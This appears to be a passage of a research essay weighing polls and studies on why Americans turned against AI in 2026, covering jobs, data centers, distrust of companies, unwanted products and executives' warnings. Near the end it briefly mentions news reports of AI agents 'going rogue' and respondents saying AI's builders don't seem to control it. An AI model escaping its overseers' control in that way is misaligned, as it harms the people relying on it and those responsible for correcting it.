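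Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen now emphasize a simpler figure. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026) reported that between November 2022 and June 2026 young workers' employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). On the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. The older 16% figure is not directly comparable with the 19% because it was calculated by a different method.

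Some of the gap may have nothing to do with AI. Young workers' employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, but adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation with a college degree halves the difference to 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work leaves 8 points, with a 95% range from 19 points worse to 3 points better. The researchers note that education could be either a rival explanation or the way AI has its effect, since AI may be best at what people learn from textbooks. They also found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment at the firms they studied grew by 6%, and by 4% in the most exposed occupations.

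Critics of the original study blamed interest rates, overhiring by technology companies, remote work and the pandemic, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) argued for the interest-rate explanation and quoted Federal Reserve officials who called AI's impact on employment "limited" so far. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) replied that interest rates affect employment in general but don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more. The August revision of the study strengthened that reply, because the gap kept growing long after rates had peaked.

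In the other study, the AI company Anthropic calculated what share of each occupation's tasks people already use its model Claude for at work, giving full weight to tasks Claude does on its own and half weight to those where it assists. Computer programmers were the most exposed, at 75%. Anthropic found that women and older, better-educated and better-paid employees are more common in the most exposed professions. NBC wrongly reported this as a finding that, in those professions, such employees run a higher risk of losing their jobs. Anthropic also compared unemployment in the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among the 30% who had no exposure.

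The gap between those groups had hardly changed since ChatGPT's release, although the method could have detected a change of about one percentage point. But Anthropic found that workers aged 22 to 25 were starting jobs in exposed occupations at a rate 14% lower than in 2022, a result it called "just barely statistically significant".

The press coverage was more alarming than the study. *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace* (Angelo, 2026), an article in Fortune, said in its headline that a "Great Recession for white-collar workers" was "absolutely possible". Anthropic had used that phrase for a hypothetical doubling of unemployment among exposed workers, from 3% to 6%, to illustrate what its method could detect. The study came out in early March, just after NBC's interviews ended, so neither it nor the headline could have influenced the poll.

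### Evidence from later in 2026

Several other researchers found little or no effect. Economists at Yale's Budget Lab looked at whether the mix of occupations was changing, which should happen if AI were eliminating some kinds of work. Brookings reported that the labor market was mostly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The lab's October 2026 analysis still found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

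In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) studied a group whose jobs AI seemed most likely to affect. They used a monthly government survey to track people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree through the summer of 2026, when the new graduates were looking for work. Unemployment in this group did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without a degree. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking added nearly two points to the unemployment rate, but there was still no significant increase. Fairlie and Wu also tested whether unemployment in 2026 varied with an occupation's exposure to AI and its suitability for remote work, and found some evidence of a link only with remote work.

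In November, *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found by contrast that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. It had risen because workers in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, and they weren't leaving their old ones any faster. Both papers could be right, because Fairlie and Wu compared 2026 with the previous four years, while Kaymak measured the rise since late 2022, part of which could have happened before 2026.

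Two weeks later, Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, described a report in which the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would have produced. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers thought the cause was slower hiring, not layoffs, and cautioned that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom could account for part of the gap. White-collar job growth could also have slowed without AI, so the 15-year trend is a weak baseline.

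AI probably accounts for a modest share of the slowdown in hiring. *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) describes exposure to AI as an important but not dominant factor in the falling chances of finding a job. Less exposed workers accounted for about half of the decline since mid-2023.

AI has probably made it somewhat harder for young people to get started in some occupations, but there is no good evidence yet of mass layoffs. As the Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn't Happened* argued, young workers had a real problem whether or not AI caused it. Roberts's explanation may not depend much on how much of the problem AI caused, because a graduate who has sent out a hundred applications without success could blame AI either way.

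### What people expect

In March 2026, 70% of adults told Quinnipiac University that AI was likely to reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. Only 7% expected an increase. Young adults were the most pessimistic about jobs, but they weren't the most concerned about AI in general.

| Generation (year born) | Expect fewer jobs | Very concerned about AI | Very or somewhat excited about AI |
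|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z (1997–2008) | 81% | 35% | 35% |
| Millennials (1981–1996) | 71% | 39% | 41% |
| Gen X (1965–1980) | 67% | 36% | 36% |
| Baby boomers (1946–1964) | 66% | 39% | 34% |
| Silent generation (1928–1945) | 57% | 31% | 20% |

Gen Z was 15 points more likely than baby boomers to expect fewer jobs, yet slightly less likely to be very concerned about AI. This is only weak evidence against the jobs explanation, because Pew's surveys showed that concern about AI and dislike of it can follow different age patterns.

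In October, 65% of respondents, including majorities in every age, party and income group, saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, according to ABC News. Because this fear is so widespread, it can help explain why AI is unpopular overall, but it is less useful for explaining why some groups dislike AI much more than others.

Job loss isn't always people's main worry. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described a poll in which 21% were most concerned about losing jobs, 29% about higher electricity costs, and 24% about blackouts. The list of options seems to have leaned toward electricity, and one with more kinds of job worries might have produced a different order.

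Few workers report having lost a job to AI. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon had YouGov survey 1,250 US workers in the summer of 2026, and about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Three times as many said they had received a promotion or other advancement related to AI. But the survey couldn't detect the main effect that economists have found, because someone who never got an interview can't know whether AI was the reason, and a survey of workers leaves out people who have never had a job.

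### Could job fears explain the age gap?

In the NBC poll, voters under 35 gave AI a net rating 32 points lower than older voters did. Quinnipiac's figures can be used to estimate how much of that gap could come from young people's greater pessimism about jobs. About 81% of Gen Z expected fewer jobs, compared with roughly 67% of everyone older, a difference of 14 points.

If everyone who expected fewer jobs disliked AI and everyone else liked it, the two groups' net scores would be minus 100 and plus 100, a difference of 200 points. The age gap would still be only 0.14 × 200, or 28 points. With a more realistic difference of 60 points, it would be about 8 points, or a quarter of the gap NBC found.

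The estimate is rough because the polls used different age groups and both have sampling error. It also assumes that everyone who expects fewer jobs is equally bothered by the prospect, though a 24-year-old looking for a first job has more reason to mind than a retired teacher. Job fears could explain most of the age gap only if young people mind the prospect much more than older people do, and neither poll measured that.

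### Are the most exposed workers the most hostile?

If people dislike AI because it threatens their work, those in the most exposed occupations should dislike it most. Anthropic found that the most exposed workers earned 47% more on average than workers with no exposure, and that about 17% of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed. But better-off and better-educated voters mind AI least. In the April Fox News poll, 54% of voters in households with incomes of at least $100,000 viewed AI favorably, while 60% of women without a college degree viewed it unfavorably (Fox News, *Meta's $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce*, 2026).

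Pessimism about jobs isn't higher among workers who are more exposed to AI, either. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, 71% of white-collar workers and 73% of blue-collar workers expected fewer jobs, although AI can do far more of the work in a typical office than on a building site.

The job-loss explanation fits women better. Anthropic's most exposed group was 16 percentage points more likely to be female than the unexposed group, and women rate AI lower than men do in most polls. Women were also more likely than men to be very concerned about AI in Quinnipiac's poll (44% to 32%). But women may have other reasons, such as faked sexual images or children's safety, and the difference in exposure doesn't show whether jobs or these other concerns explain their views.

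Roberts's point about education also depends on which question people are asked. Quinnipiac found that 43% of college graduates were excited about AI, compared with 31% of people without a degree, which fits what Roberts saw in NBC's data. But graduates were also more likely to be concerned, by 86% to 77%. They seem to see both more promise and more risk in AI, perhaps because they use it more.

A defender of the jobs explanation could say that exposure is a poor measure of threat, because people's opinion of AI depends on whether they expect it to replace them or help them. A lawyer who uses AI to draft contracts in half the time is highly exposed and may be earning more as a result. NBC found that white-collar workers had used AI much more than blue-collar workers, which fits this view. The view is plausible, but it differs from the claim that exposed workers are afraid, and testing it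 would require asking people whether they expect AI to replace them or help them.

### First jobs and senior jobs

The revised paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly supports that reply. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Workers over 40 had slightly faster employment growth in occupations where people mostly use AI as an aid. The researchers suggest that AI replaces knowledge that people can write down, which is most of what a new graduate offers, and makes experience more valuable.

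This matches the extremes in NBC's poll quite well. Voters under 35 were at minus 44, and men over 50, many of whom are senior or retired, were at plus 2. It could also explain why AI is unpopular with the young and popular with the well-off, even though both groups include many office workers.

The match would be more convincing if the young people most affected were also the most hostile. Exposed occupations more often require a degree, so young graduates should be gloomier than other young people. But in the Harvard poll, the two groups were equally pessimistic on balance about their opportunities. That isn't decisive, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar employment gap in occupations that don't require a degree. NBC's pollsters could compare young office workers with young manual workers, but their sample probably includes fewer than a hundred of each, enough to detect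 only a very large difference.

### Fear for other people's jobs

Fear for one's own job leaves much of the hostility to AI unexplained. In March, 30% of employed adults told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. In NBC's sample, 62% of voters had jobs, 3% were students and 3% were looking for work. If NBC's workers were as worried as Quinnipiac's, about 19% of all voters would have feared for their own jobs. Adding every student and job seeker would bring the total to 25%. Since 46% of voters had negative feelings toward AI, at least 21% would have disliked it without having this fear, nearly half of those who disliked it.

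Respondents who weren't afraid for their own jobs could still have been afraid for someone else's. Baby boomers have few working years left, but two-thirds of them expected fewer jobs, and many have children or grandchildren who are starting out. People can also object to mass unemployment because it would be bad for the country.

These motives make the jobs explanation harder to refute but less informative. If fear for one's children were a major cause, parents and grandparents should rate AI lower than childless people of the same age. The most favorable group in NBC's poll, men over 50, must include many fathers. Those men might have been even more positive without children, so the result doesn't rule out the idea, but it doesn't support it either.

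### Executives' own forecasts

People could have picked up their fears from the companies that build AI. In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could eliminate about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Others have since given similar warnings. Fairlie and Wu quote Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, who worried that 2026's graduates could face "the highest unemployment rate among them in years", but their own results for that summer did not show this.

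Executives disagree with each other, however. Nvidia's Jensen Huang called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense", and the investor Marc Andreessen said companies were using AI as an excuse for cuts they wanted to make anyway. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he had expected AI to displace more workers by now. Trump also dismissed concerns about jobs, telling NBC News in February that people had said the same about the internet and robots.

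An explanation based on forecasts of job losses fits some of the polling well. Quinnipiac University found that white-collar and blue-collar workers were about equally pessimistic, and that far more people expected trouble for the country than for themselves. Both findings make sense if people get their expectations from the news instead of from their own workplaces.

The timing fits less well, because 56% already expected fewer jobs in Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll, the month before Amodei's forecast. That share rose by 14 points over the next year, as the warnings and the job market both got worse. But people also soured on AI in areas that have little to do with employment. For instance, the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%. Job forecasts may have contributed to a wider change of mood, but they are unlikely to have caused all of it.

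Forecasts that everyone hears also can't alone explain why young people and women under 50 are so much more negative than men over 50. They could explain the gap only if they frightened some groups more than others, which would again depend on who has the most to lose.

### Job fear and dislike in the same people

The most direct evidence would be a survey that compares ratings of AI from people who fear for their jobs with ratings from people who don't. NBC didn't publish a question about AI and jobs. Quinnipiac and ABC News asked about both jobs and AI's overall effects, but they reported the answers separately. The Federal Reserve survey from October 2025 comes closer. It found that people who used AI at work were more likely to expect it to help their careers than to replace them, but this links expectations to use of AI, not to dislike of it.

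Quinnipiac could run the comparison with data it already has. Its March poll included 800 employed adults, of whom about 240 were concerned about their jobs and 550 were not. If the share saying AI does more harm than good were at least about nine points higher in the concerned group, the difference would be too large to put down to chance. Adding age, sex and education to the analysis would show whether job fears account for the group differences Roberts was trying to explain.

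Even a large difference wouldn't prove that job fears cause the dislike. Someone who already dislikes AI, perhaps because of faked videos or distrust of the companies, may be more ready to believe that it will destroy jobs. To test whether job fears lead to dislike, pollsters could show a random half of their respondents a forecast like Amodei's before asking everyone to rate AI. If the forecast lowered the ratings, and lowered them most among the young, that would support Roberts's explanation much better than a comparison of group averages can.

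## Data centers, AI companies and warnings as explanations of the backlash

Writers gave several reasons besides lost jobs for AI's unpopularity. Within a week of NBC's interviews, Tangermann also blamed higher electricity bills, AI products that people couldn't escape, and the military's use of AI against Iran. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) added the fear that AI would make the rich richer. The economist Paul Krugman, in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, listed the AI companies' own warnings among the causes. Several executives agreed that warnings had done damage, but they tended to blame warnings made by others.

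Krugman denied that the backlash was ordinary wariness of anything new. In a 1999 survey, Americans were very positive about computers, and in 2015 71% told Pew that technology companies had a positive effect on the country.

### When people turned against data centers

Krugman called data centers a highly visible reminder of AI's costs, because they use land, electricity and water. People who never use a chatbot can still get higher power bills or noise from a nearby data center. If this explains AI's score in NBC's poll, many voters must have turned against data centers by early March.

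Navigator's figures suggest that most of the growth in opposition to data centers came after the NBC poll. Boudreau reported that 32% of Americans opposed a data center in their community in December 2025 and 58% did in September 2026. Strong opposition rose from 17% to 36%. If the growth was steady, only about a third of it had happened when NBC's pollsters began calling.

Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* puts the rise earlier, with two-thirds of it before 2026. In its online polls of registered voters, local opposition went from 26% in March 2025 to 52% that December and 65% in April 2026. The two pollsters' December figures are 20 points apart, five times the margin of error on the difference. Differences in question wording or in how the pollsters found respondents must account for most of that gap.

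Other pollsters also found a lot of concern before March. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, reported that 38% of adults already thought in January that data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs. EPIC, an energy institute at the University of Chicago, reported in *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* that 41% of respondents to its 2025 poll with AP-NORC were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment. That share was 53% in July 2026, according to Labow (2026), in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI*.

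Two other surveys measured opposition to local data centers around the time of NBC's poll. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found 71% opposed in March, while Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* found 49% opposed in February and March. Gallup offered only degrees of support and opposition, while Annenberg also let people say they neither supported nor opposed a data center, which a quarter did in its summer survey.

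| Pollster | Measure | Before NBC's poll | Around the time of the poll | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research | Oppose a local data center | 26% (March 2025), 52% (December 2025) | – | 65% (April) |
| Boudreau (Navigator) | Oppose a local data center | 32% (December 2025) | – | 58% (September) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Oppose a local data center | – | 49% | 61% (June–July) |
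| Gallup | Oppose a local data center | – | 71% | – |
| Kennedy (Pew) | Data centers mostly bad for home energy costs | 38% (January 2026) | – | 50% (August) |
| Labow (AP-NORC) | Extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact | 41% (2025) | – | 53% (July) |

Fortune (2026) wrote that Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup had found that opposition to data centers first became a majority in February and March 2026. Gallup can't have found a shift, because it had never asked about data centers before that March. Change Research had already found a majority opposed in December.

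The timing therefore doesn't rule out data centers as a cause of AI's minus 20 rating. Between a third and two-thirds of Americans probably already opposed having one nearby, and that share kept growing.

### Did data centers turn people against AI?

Annenberg's two surveys provide the best test because most of the same people answered both. Between winter and summer, opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points. If each new opponent had also become pessimistic about AI, the share expecting AI to harm the country would have risen by about as much. That share was 42% in winter and 39% in summer. Among the people who took both surveys, any rise in it was probably at most about two points.

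This is strong evidence that people can turn against data centers without changing their minds about AI. It isn't conclusive, because the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked what AI would do to the country over ten years. A person could start to dislike AI because of a power bill and still answer that question the same way. Navigator asked how people felt about AI, and AI's net score fell by 17 points over the months when opposition to data centers rose by 26. But AI's rating recovered in October, and opponents of data centers still won nearly all the local ballot measures in November.

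Data centers also don't explain why some groups in NBC's poll disliked AI so much more than others. In March, Gallup found no meaningful differences in opposition to local data centers by age, education or income, but NBC's youngest voters were far more hostile to AI than older ones, and its better-off voters were far less hostile than the rest. The explanation does fit women, 55% of whom strongly opposed a local data center, compared with 43% of men.

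Young people's views of data centers may have diverged from other adults' later. In 2025, adults under 30 were about as worried about AI's environmental impact as everyone else. By July 2026 they were the most worried age group, at 60%, and Annenberg found them the most opposed to local data centers. No published poll shows whether this change came before or after NBC's interviews.

Boudreau pointed out that AI is less popular in rural areas, where developers are building many data centers. Its net score was minus 18 among rural Americans and plus 2 among urban ones. The rural dislike of AI probably has other causes as well, such as age and income. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026) report in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* that 87% of existing data centers are in urban areas. Most of the planned ones are rural, so rural people could be reacting to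 proposals, but Gallup found about the same opposition to data centers in cities and in the country.

Dislike of AI could also lead people to oppose data centers. Change Research tested this in April by describing data centers to some voters as powering AI and to others only as storing and processing data. National opposition was 55% with the mention of AI and 51% without it, a difference about as large as its margin of error. Mentioning AI barely changed opposition to local construction. Some voters may have thought of AI anyway, but the result suggests that most opponents object to the buildings themselves.

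In April, Gallup asked opponents of data centers for their reasons. Half mentioned the use of resources, including 18% who cited water and 18% who cited energy, and about a fifth mentioned the quality of life nearby. Most of the reasons other than resources, pollution, quality of life and costs concerned AI itself.

Power bills are a less common reason for opposing data centers than press coverage implies. Only 15% of the opponents mentioned higher bills, according to Pluribus News. When pollsters raise the topic, it ranks first. In Navigator's September survey, 44% picked higher utility costs as a concern about data centers, ahead of water at 38%, and in December 65% of voters surveyed by Change Research said they were very concerned about energy prices. People seem to care about their bills, but many think of water or noise first.

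### Distrust of AI companies and the rich

In an interview with Ramakrishnan and Sanders, a retired woman in Massachusetts complained that decisions about data centers "are being made for the company". Some writers see this as the real objection to AI in general. Talking Points Memo's *AI, ‘Populism’ and the Centibillionaire Shangri-La* asked how much of the opposition was "anti-oligarchic sentiment", since a few enormously rich people make the big decisions. The journalist Jasmine Sun, in *AI populism's warning shots*, described a worldview she called AI populism, in which AI is "an elite political project to be resisted". People who hold it don't much care whether ChatGPT is useful to them.

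Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, gave a milder explanation when he told The Atlantic for *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026) that many Americans, judging by what technology has done over the past 20 years, don't expect to be among AI's winners.

NBC's own poll contains some evidence of resentment. In it, 59% of voters agreed that the economic and political systems are "stacked against people like me". Of the 625 voters who heard the statement that the very rich and powerful are above the law, 84% agreed, and most of those thought the problem had grown worse over the past five or ten years.

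These totals don't show that the people who agreed with the statements also dislike AI. Since 59% of voters called the system stacked and 46% had negative feelings about AI, the share who did both could be anywhere from 5% to 46%. That would be between 8% and 78% of the voters who called the system stacked. The statement about the rich is little help in distinguishing AI's critics from its supporters, because 84% of voters agreed with it, and nearly everyone who likes AI could be among them.

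NBC's pollsters could settle part of this with their existing data by comparing the AI ratings of the roughly 590 voters who called the system stacked with those of the 380 who disagreed. The share rating AI negatively would have to differ by more than about six points between the groups to be statistically significant, or eight points with a design effect of 1.5.

The question's history is another reason for caution. In September 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, 57% of voters called the system stacked, and in April 1992 the figure was 59%, the same as in 2026, so the feeling is evidently much older than the backlash against AI. It also didn't prevent people from liking technology companies. In October 2015, 54% of adults called the system stacked, and that same year 71% told Pew that technology companies were good for the country.

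Something must have since connected the old resentment with technology. Krugman thinks it was the damage done by social media and the declining quality of the companies' products. By 2022 the goodwill of 2015 was gone, so people already distrusted AI's makers when it arrived. This timing supports the explanation better than the NBC totals do. The explanation could show why AI started with a worse reputation than the internet had, but it is less useful for explaining why AI's ratings worsened between 2025 and 2026.

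A Quinnipiac University poll in September found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. But only 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their lives, so at least 21% distrusted the leaders without expecting AI to harm them on balance.

Navigator Research asked about four leaders by name in October.

| Name | Company | Favorable | Unfavorable | Net score | Unfamiliar |
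|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | xAI (also owner of X) | 36% | 56% | −20 | – |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 27% | 53% | −26 | – |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | 13% | 22% | −9 | 65% |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | 6% | 12% | −6 | 83% |

Altman and Amodei run the companies that make two of the best-known chatbots, but most Americans had no opinion of either man, so dislike of them can't account for much of the dislike of AI. Musk and Zuckerberg are well known enough that dislike of them could contribute, though both were famous for other things before AI.

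AI's ratings divide the parties much less sharply than Musk's do, which suggests that people don't judge AI by him. Musk's net score among Republicans was plus 31. If Republicans made up about 42% of the sample, his score among everyone else was about minus 57, a gap of about 88 points. For AI the gap was about 24 points.

Musk's influence is easier to see in views of Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL* recorded the spoken answers of 1,087 adults in late March and early April. Their opinions of Grok mostly followed their existing opinions of Musk, not the quality of the chatbot. But most respondents couldn't tell AI companies apart, so they had little to say about particular ones. Those with an opinion viewed Palantir and xAI most negatively, and several people praised Anthropic for refusing to help the government with domestic surveillance and autonomous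 weapons. So a company's conduct can improve its reputation, at least among the minority who follow the news closely enough to notice.

The writer Dave Karpf objected to the label "AI populism", which Sun had used after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. Karpf thought the suspect took the risk of human extinction too seriously, and that it was a mistake to call his act populist. By Sun's account, the suspect had written about extinction and also called AI executives "sociopaths/psychopaths", so both motives may have been present, though one attacker's views are poor evidence of what voters think.

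### Products people didn't ask for

Krugman also argues that companies are forcing AI on people. Employers require workers to use it, partly because investors reward companies that adopt it quickly, and Google put AI into its search results without an option to turn it off. Being forced to use AI can make people resent it even if it works.

Nilay Patel, editor of The Verge, made a related argument in an April essay that Gruber (2026) quoted. Patel cited NBC's poll and wrote that young people in particular "hate AI more and more as they encounter it". He got two of the poll's details wrong. He wrote that nearly two-thirds had used ChatGPT or Copilot in the last month, but NBC found 56% for the past two or three months. He also put AI only a little above "the war in Iran", but NBC had voters rate Iran itself, which finished 33 points below AI.

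Annenberg's surveys go against the simplest form of Patel's argument, that contact with AI products is the main thing putting people off. Heavy users were the least negative about AI in both surveys. In the summer survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that the gap between heavy users and non-users remained after adjusting for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion.

The trend among young people is also hard to attribute to more contact with AI. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* cited Gallup's finding that the share of Gen Z who felt angry about AI rose from 22% to 31% in a year, while the share who felt excited fell from 36% to 22%. Their use of AI hardly changed over the same period.

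Patel and Krugman could reply that these surveys measure the wrong kind of contact with AI, because someone who opens a chatbot every day has usually chosen to. They have in mind contact that people didn't choose, such as an AI summary above the search results or a customer service line with no human on it. Many people who report never using AI will have met both. The argument is plausible but untested, because no published poll has compared people's ratings of AI with how often they run into AI they didn't want.

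There is more polling on harmful AI products than on unwanted ones. In October, Navigator Research found that 72% of Americans were concerned about AI flooding the internet with fake content, and 75% about criminals and others using it for cyberattacks. Annenberg's respondents expected AI to make online news and information less accurate, with a net score of minus 39, and the score for children's safety online was even lower.

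Many people who worry about fakes have a good or neutral opinion of AI. Only 45% of Americans in Navigator's survey viewed AI unfavorably, so at least 27% were concerned about fake content without disliking AI. Many evidently see fakes as a serious problem with a technology they want to keep.

In Slingshot Strategies' interviews, people in every group reacted more viscerally against Grok sharing sexualized images of women and minors than against anything else in the survey. A scandal like that could do a lot to turn women against AI, and women do rate AI lower than men do. But the interviewers raised the subject, so the answers don't show how many people had it in mind when they thought about AI in general.

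Schools are harder to judge because the polls differ. Annenberg's net score for education and skills was only minus 11, one of the mildest of its 13 areas, while 64% of adults told Quinnipiac in March that AI would do more harm than good in education. Annenberg let people say the good and bad effects would be equal, which probably explains much of the difference. None of these pollsters published AI ratings for parents and non-parents separately, though parents might be expected to have the firmest views on schools and online safety.

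### The industry's complaint about warnings

In January, two months before NBC's poll, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that "very well-respected people" had "done a lot of damage" by telling a "doomer narrative" that came from science fiction, according to TechSpot. By May he was blaming other, overconfident chief executives for the predictions of disaster, Ma (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*.

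Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs at OpenAI, made the same complaint in April. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*, reported his comments alongside NBC's figures. A week after the attack on Altman's house, Lehane called some of the public conversation "not necessarily responsible" and said it had consequences. He wanted the industry to explain how AI would benefit people and their families. Altman asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric".

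In Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, the journalist Casey Newton replied that the rhetoric had come from Altman and his fellow executives. In 2015 Altman had called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Newton, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, thought the public was taking the executives at their word.

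Krugman believes the executives made these warnings for money. A technology that could replace half the workforce sounds valuable to investors, and a business afraid of falling behind will buy it sooner. Microsoft's Satya Nadella seemed to share some of this irritation, telling the Wall Street Journal that companies couldn't say white-collar jobs were finished and AI might be a weapon, and then ask for all the power to build data centers. The financial motive is plausible for recent job forecasts but less so for Altman's 2015 remark, because OpenAI had nothing to sell then.

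Sun criticized AI executives for speaking as if only investors and recruits were listening, and AI safety advocates for spending years on extinction while dismissing harms to jobs and mental health as short-term. She accepted that both groups may have been honest.

Critics and executives mostly agree that warnings helped turn the public against AI, but they disagree about who is to blame and whether a change of tone would help. The Atlantic argued that the industry misunderstands the problem if it expects new messaging to end the backlash. *The world is not a database* approvingly quotes Patel's similar argument that advertising can't talk people out of reacting to what they experience. AI companies employ plenty of talented marketers, so poor marketing is unlikely to explain AI's net rating of minus 20.

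### Do warnings change minds?

A good argument about AI risk can change an audience's views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event on a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The event took place in the same month as NBC's last interviews. Respondents' median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

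Since most voters are new to the subject, this seems to support Huang. But the audience had chosen to attend and was already very worried. Everyone surveyed had heard the talk, so there was no comparison group, and the second survey could measure only the immediate effect. The event also lasted far longer than it takes to read a headline. Someone who raises their estimate of the risk doesn't necessarily start to dislike the AI they use now.

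Research on how ordinary news coverage affects opinions of AI is mixed. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier studies, describes a 2024 finding that negative coverage has more influence on people who understand AI less. It also describes a 2024 US survey in which people who followed AI news felt both more trust and more fear. If coverage increases both, its net effect on AI's favorability could be small.

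The Annenberg Public Policy Center tested exposure more directly by comparing how much people had heard about AI with how much they had used it. Only use predicted their outlook. After accounting for use, people who had heard a lot about AI were no more pessimistic than those who had heard little. This counts against the idea that news turned the public against AI, although "heard a lot" doesn't separate frightening stories from enthusiastic ones.

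A surge in warnings about AI in the autumn of 2026 provided a natural test of whether warnings explain the backlash. In September, several AI leaders called for slower development, and news outlets reported on AI agents going rogue. Navigator Research found in early October that 83% of Americans were hearing news about AI. Active news consumers were more likely than passive ones to be hearing negative stories (71% to 60%). Yet AI's favorable rating rose from 42% to 46% between September and October.

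That rise may have been partly chance, but the warnings evidently didn't cause a collapse. Consistent with this, Quinnipiac found that the share expecting more harm than good from AI hardly changed between March and late September, despite weeks of warnings. If warnings had a large and rapid effect on opinion, at least one of these two pollsters should have found it.

A defender of Huang's view could answer that people had been hearing about extinction since 2023 and mass unemployment since 2025, and may have already turned against AI by the time of the September warnings. Such a slow effect is hard to rule out, because no poll has followed the same people over those years and recorded what they heard.

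The September warnings may have gained an audience because AI was already unpopular, as much as they contributed to that unpopularity. In its account of the warnings, Fortune noted that there was no public backlash when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak about the dangers. By 2026 there was one, which may be why similar warnings spread so widely.

Comparisons between countries might help separate media effects from the other explanations. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that North American news about AI emphasizes caution more than coverage elsewhere does. But much of the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for how negative the articles were, and North American coverage was also more negative in articles that weren't mainly about AI, so editors there don't seem to be singling AI out. Negative coverage could help explain why Americans are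 more pessimistic than people in countries with more positive coverage, but longstanding negativity can't explain why opinion got worse in a single year.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reports that differences in media framing across Europe correlate with differences in public opinion. This doesn't isolate the media's effect either, because countries also differ in trust in government, job security and number of data centers, and journalists may be reflecting their readers' mood. A useful comparison would need countries that resemble the United States in most of these ways and differ in only one.

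### Reasons in people's own words

Open-ended questions let people give reasons that pollsters didn't think to list. In Slingshot Strategies' interviews, which began less than three weeks after NBC's ended, the most common worries about AI were a lack of regulation, lost jobs, and misinformation and deepfakes. The largest group, 33%, was "concerned but mixed". A 52-year-old man in Ohio called AI "scary and intriguing at the same time" and said he was using it more and more.

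Data centers don't appear in Slingshot's summary of the main worries. People cite water and power when pollsters ask why they oppose data centers, but rules, jobs and fakes when asked about AI. This fits Annenberg's evidence that opinions of data centers and AI can change separately.

Extinction isn't among the main worries either, though a few people said that even the builders of AI don't seem to control it. One woman opposed AI in war because of Hollywood films, which "never" end well. Her answer is close to what Huang complained about, but it was one of more than a thousand.

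People's own accounts therefore support fear of lost jobs and of fakes as explanations of the backlash more than they support data centers or catastrophe. The wish for regulation is harder to classify because it could come from distrust of the companies, fear of the technology, or a belief that any powerful industry needs rules. Some respondents did mention companies putting profit ahead of safety, and a musician in California objected to companies using artists' work without payment and to AI "funneling the money upward".

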